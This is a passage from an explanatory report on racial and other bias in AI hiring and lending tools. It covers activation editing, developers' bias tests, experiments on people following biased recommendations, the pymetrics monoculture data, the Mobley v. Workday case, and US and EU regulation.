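Editing activations requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that developers set during training. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can do it. Customers who use Claude, GPT or Gemini through the developer's service usually can't, so they must rely on instructions, redaction and their choice of model, as Hoffstedde and colleagues point out. The developers could make the edit themselves, but Karvonen and Marks did not test it on any commercial model.

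The edit also covers only the attributes for which someone has found a direction. Karvonen and Marks found directions for race, comparing Black and White applicants, and for gender, comparing men and women, but did not test the edit for age, disability or other racial groups. An employer who used their version could close the gap between Black and White applicants without reducing a penalty for disabled applicants.

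### Developers' own tests

Developers can test their models more thoroughly than customers can, but the results they publish may not cover decisions about people. The study of Claude 2.0 by Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic did cover them. The bias section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has three parts, on political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). The table of contents lists no separate test of hiring or lending decisions. Anthropic's system card of June 30, 2026, listed the same three bias tests.

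BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about a short text. For example, the model might read about an older and a younger man in a phone shop, then be asked which of them struggled with the technology. If the text doesn't make this clear, the correct answer is that there isn't enough information. A hiring request instead requires the model to weigh qualifications and reach a decision, so a model could answer every BBQ question correctly and still favour one applicant in a matched pair.

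Anthropic may have tested hiring decisions without publishing the results. Tamkin and colleagues also wrote in 2023 that the company did not permit customers to automate the high-risk decisions they studied, which could make such tests seem less urgent. But a manager who asks Claude to score a few résumés may not think of that as automation, and could not learn from a BBQ result whether the scores depend on the applicants' names.

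## From test prompts to real decisions

Most of the gaps between groups in earlier experiments were found using invented applicants or altered copies of real applications, so nobody gained or lost a job because of them. In real hiring, such a gap matters only to the extent that the model's answers change who gets an interview, which depends on how closely recruiters follow the model and how many employers use it.

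### People who follow a biased recommendation

Employers often keep a person in charge of the final choice as a safeguard against biased software. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this safeguard on 528 people recruited online in the United States. Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. Names and memberships, such as a post in a Black student association, indicated race. The fifth candidate was clearly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him.

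The researchers simulated the AI recommendations so that they could set the bias. Each participant chose candidates first without recommendations and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased ones. The moderately biased recommendations either matched the preference for White candidates that the researchers had measured in three embedding models or reversed it. The severely biased recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

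Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often the simulated AI and the participants favoured the White candidates for eight well-paid occupations, such as nurse practitioner and management analyst.

| Recommendations | AI favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
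| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9.3% |

The often-repeated finding that people follow biased AI "up to 90% of the time" comes from the two severe conditions, though Kitahara and Yamaguchi mistakenly attribute it to moderate bias. The figure also doesn't mean that 90% of the chosen candidates were White. If p is the share of trials in which a participant chose both White candidates, each White candidate's chance of an interview is (1 + p)/2 and each non-White candidate's is (2 − p)/2. With p at 0.904, those chances are about 95% and 55%.

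Doubting the software only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when the software was severely biased against those candidates. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when a severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice a familiar stereotype more easily. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status tended to make less stereotyped choices, but none of the individual comparisons was significant.

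Participants had little reason to overrule the advice because the four candidates were equally good and time was limited, and probably few participants were experienced recruiters. The simulated biases were also far larger than the racial gaps Gao and colleagues measured in newer language models, none of which exceeded about 3 percentage points. The experiment shows that people can pass on a large bias almost unchanged, but it was too small to show whether they would also pass on a gap of 2 or 3 points.

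### Four million real applications

Evidence from real hiring is rare because software companies seldom share their data. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

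The pymetrics software judged applicants by how they played games, without reading résumés or answering prompts, so findings about it are not evidence about language models. The 12 or 16 games measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, the company trained a classifier to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The software recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and employers typically rejected the rest.

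Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is about 0.90 of the highest, well above the four-fifths threshold. But the federal guidelines apply the threshold to each job, so the researchers also calculated the ratios for each position. They counted a position as having an adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was still statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. By that standard, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% had one on Asian applicants. Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants.

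Averages can hide such disparities when they run in opposite directions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented figures:

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
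| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each position fails the four-fifths rule, but the total shows no difference, much as opposite gaps between occupations nearly cancelled out in the Bocconi experiment. In the pymetrics data, dilution probably mattered more than cancellation, because only 0.5% of positions had an adverse impact on White applicants. Positions with small disparities dominated the average and hid the large disparities in a minority of positions.

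If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have passed. Only 40% of applicants reported their race, so the true number may be higher. But these were real applicants, and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well they would have done the jobs, so the ratios cannot show whether race itself changed a recommendation.

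### When many employers share one system

An applicant rejected by one employer can normally try another, which may judge differently, but this helps less when both employers use the same software. Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If the rejections had been independent, at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any.

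This is partly because the company stored an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days. Some employers also shared the same classifier, although few applicants encountered it twice. Bommasani and colleagues repeated the analysis on data from Kline and colleagues' experiment at 108 large companies, which probably used a mix of people and different software. In that experiment, rejection by every employer was about as common as it would be if each employer had decided independently.

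The researchers also asked pymetrics to run 939 of the applicants through 495 classifiers. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But when the simulated applicants tried a more realistic range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. Some of this agreement between classifiers could reflect real differences in the applicants' ability, which the study could not measure.

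A short calculation shows what sharing does to a small gap. Suppose a model accepts 45% of group A and 42% of otherwise identical people in group B, and everyone applies to ten employers. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance of receiving no interview is:

group A: 0.55¹⁰ ≈ 0.25%

group B: 0.58¹⁰ ≈ 0.43%

The difference is about 0.18 percentage points. If all ten employers instead use one model that gives each applicant the same answer every time, 55% of group A and 58% of group B receive no interviews. That gap of 3 points is about 17 times as large. On average, members of group B get 0.3 fewer interviews than members of group A in both cases, but with the shared model, the people who lose interviews have no others.

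Sharing a model can also prevent gaps from cancelling out. If five employers favour group A by 3 points and five favour group B by 3 points, the groups do equally well overall. If all ten adopt a model that favours group A by 3 points, group B gets 30,000 fewer interviews than group A for every million applications each group sends. White applicants would face the same shortfall if employers widely adopted a model with the largest racial gap that Gao and colleagues found, which favoured Black names by 3 points.

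Real employers who use the same language model would fall between the two extremes, because their job descriptions and instructions differ and can change the model's answer. Switching to different models may not make their decisions independent. In tests by Bone and colleagues, post-training made ten mostly different models agree more often about whom to reject.

### The case against Workday

The main American lawsuit over shared hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's recommendation tools had a disparate impact on applicants based on race, age and disability. He argues that Workday, though not the employer, acted as the employers' agent, and in July 2024 the court let the claims proceed, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). If that argument succeeds, applicants could hold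 one supplier responsible instead of suing each employer separately.

In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the legal test for that step as a low bar. More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026, the judge let claims under California law proceed because Workday is headquartered there, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports.

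Workday asked the court on November 10, 2026, to break up the age group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. The company argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each employer configures the software differently, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the people who joined the group. It adds that applicants described the same rejections and silence whether or not the employer had switched on a disputed feature, which 112 employers had done and nearly 500 had not. The hearing is on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminated.

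The experiment by Wilson and colleagues is relevant to Workday's first argument because it shows that a recommendation can determine a choice that a person formally makes, but it cannot show that this happened at any of Workday's customers. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. A matched-pair test would avoid that problem because the testers would set the ages themselves, but it would not identify which real applicants the software had scored.

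The disputed features include one that compares a résumé with a job posting and another that finds past applicants for recruiters. The case concerns hiring software in general, so a ruling would not directly settle who is responsible when a manager asks a chatbot to judge an applicant.

### Federal policy, audits and the EU AI Act

US federal agencies have moved away from disparate-impact claims while this private lawsuit has continued. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give such claims low priority (Executive Order 14281). The Justice Department's opinion on the EEOC guidelines and the consumer bureau's rule on credit followed in 2026. These changes make a low adverse impact ratio less likely to lead to federal action, but they leave the ban on disparate treatment in place.

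New York City began enforcing its audit rule for automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, in July 2023. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day and that a state audit in December 2025 criticised the enforcement. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide whether theirs qualifies. An audit can also miss disparities like those at pymetrics, because the city's guidance appears to let auditors pool a supplier's data from many employers and positions. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a separate calculation for each position. Connecticut took a different approach in a law that came into force on October 1, 2026. Mills reports that it bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

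The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Suppliers of such systems have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep documentation and make human oversight possible. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027, at the latest. Oversight would need to be more than having a person approve the model's choices, since participants in the résumé experiment were free to reject the recommendations and still reproduced most of the bias in them.
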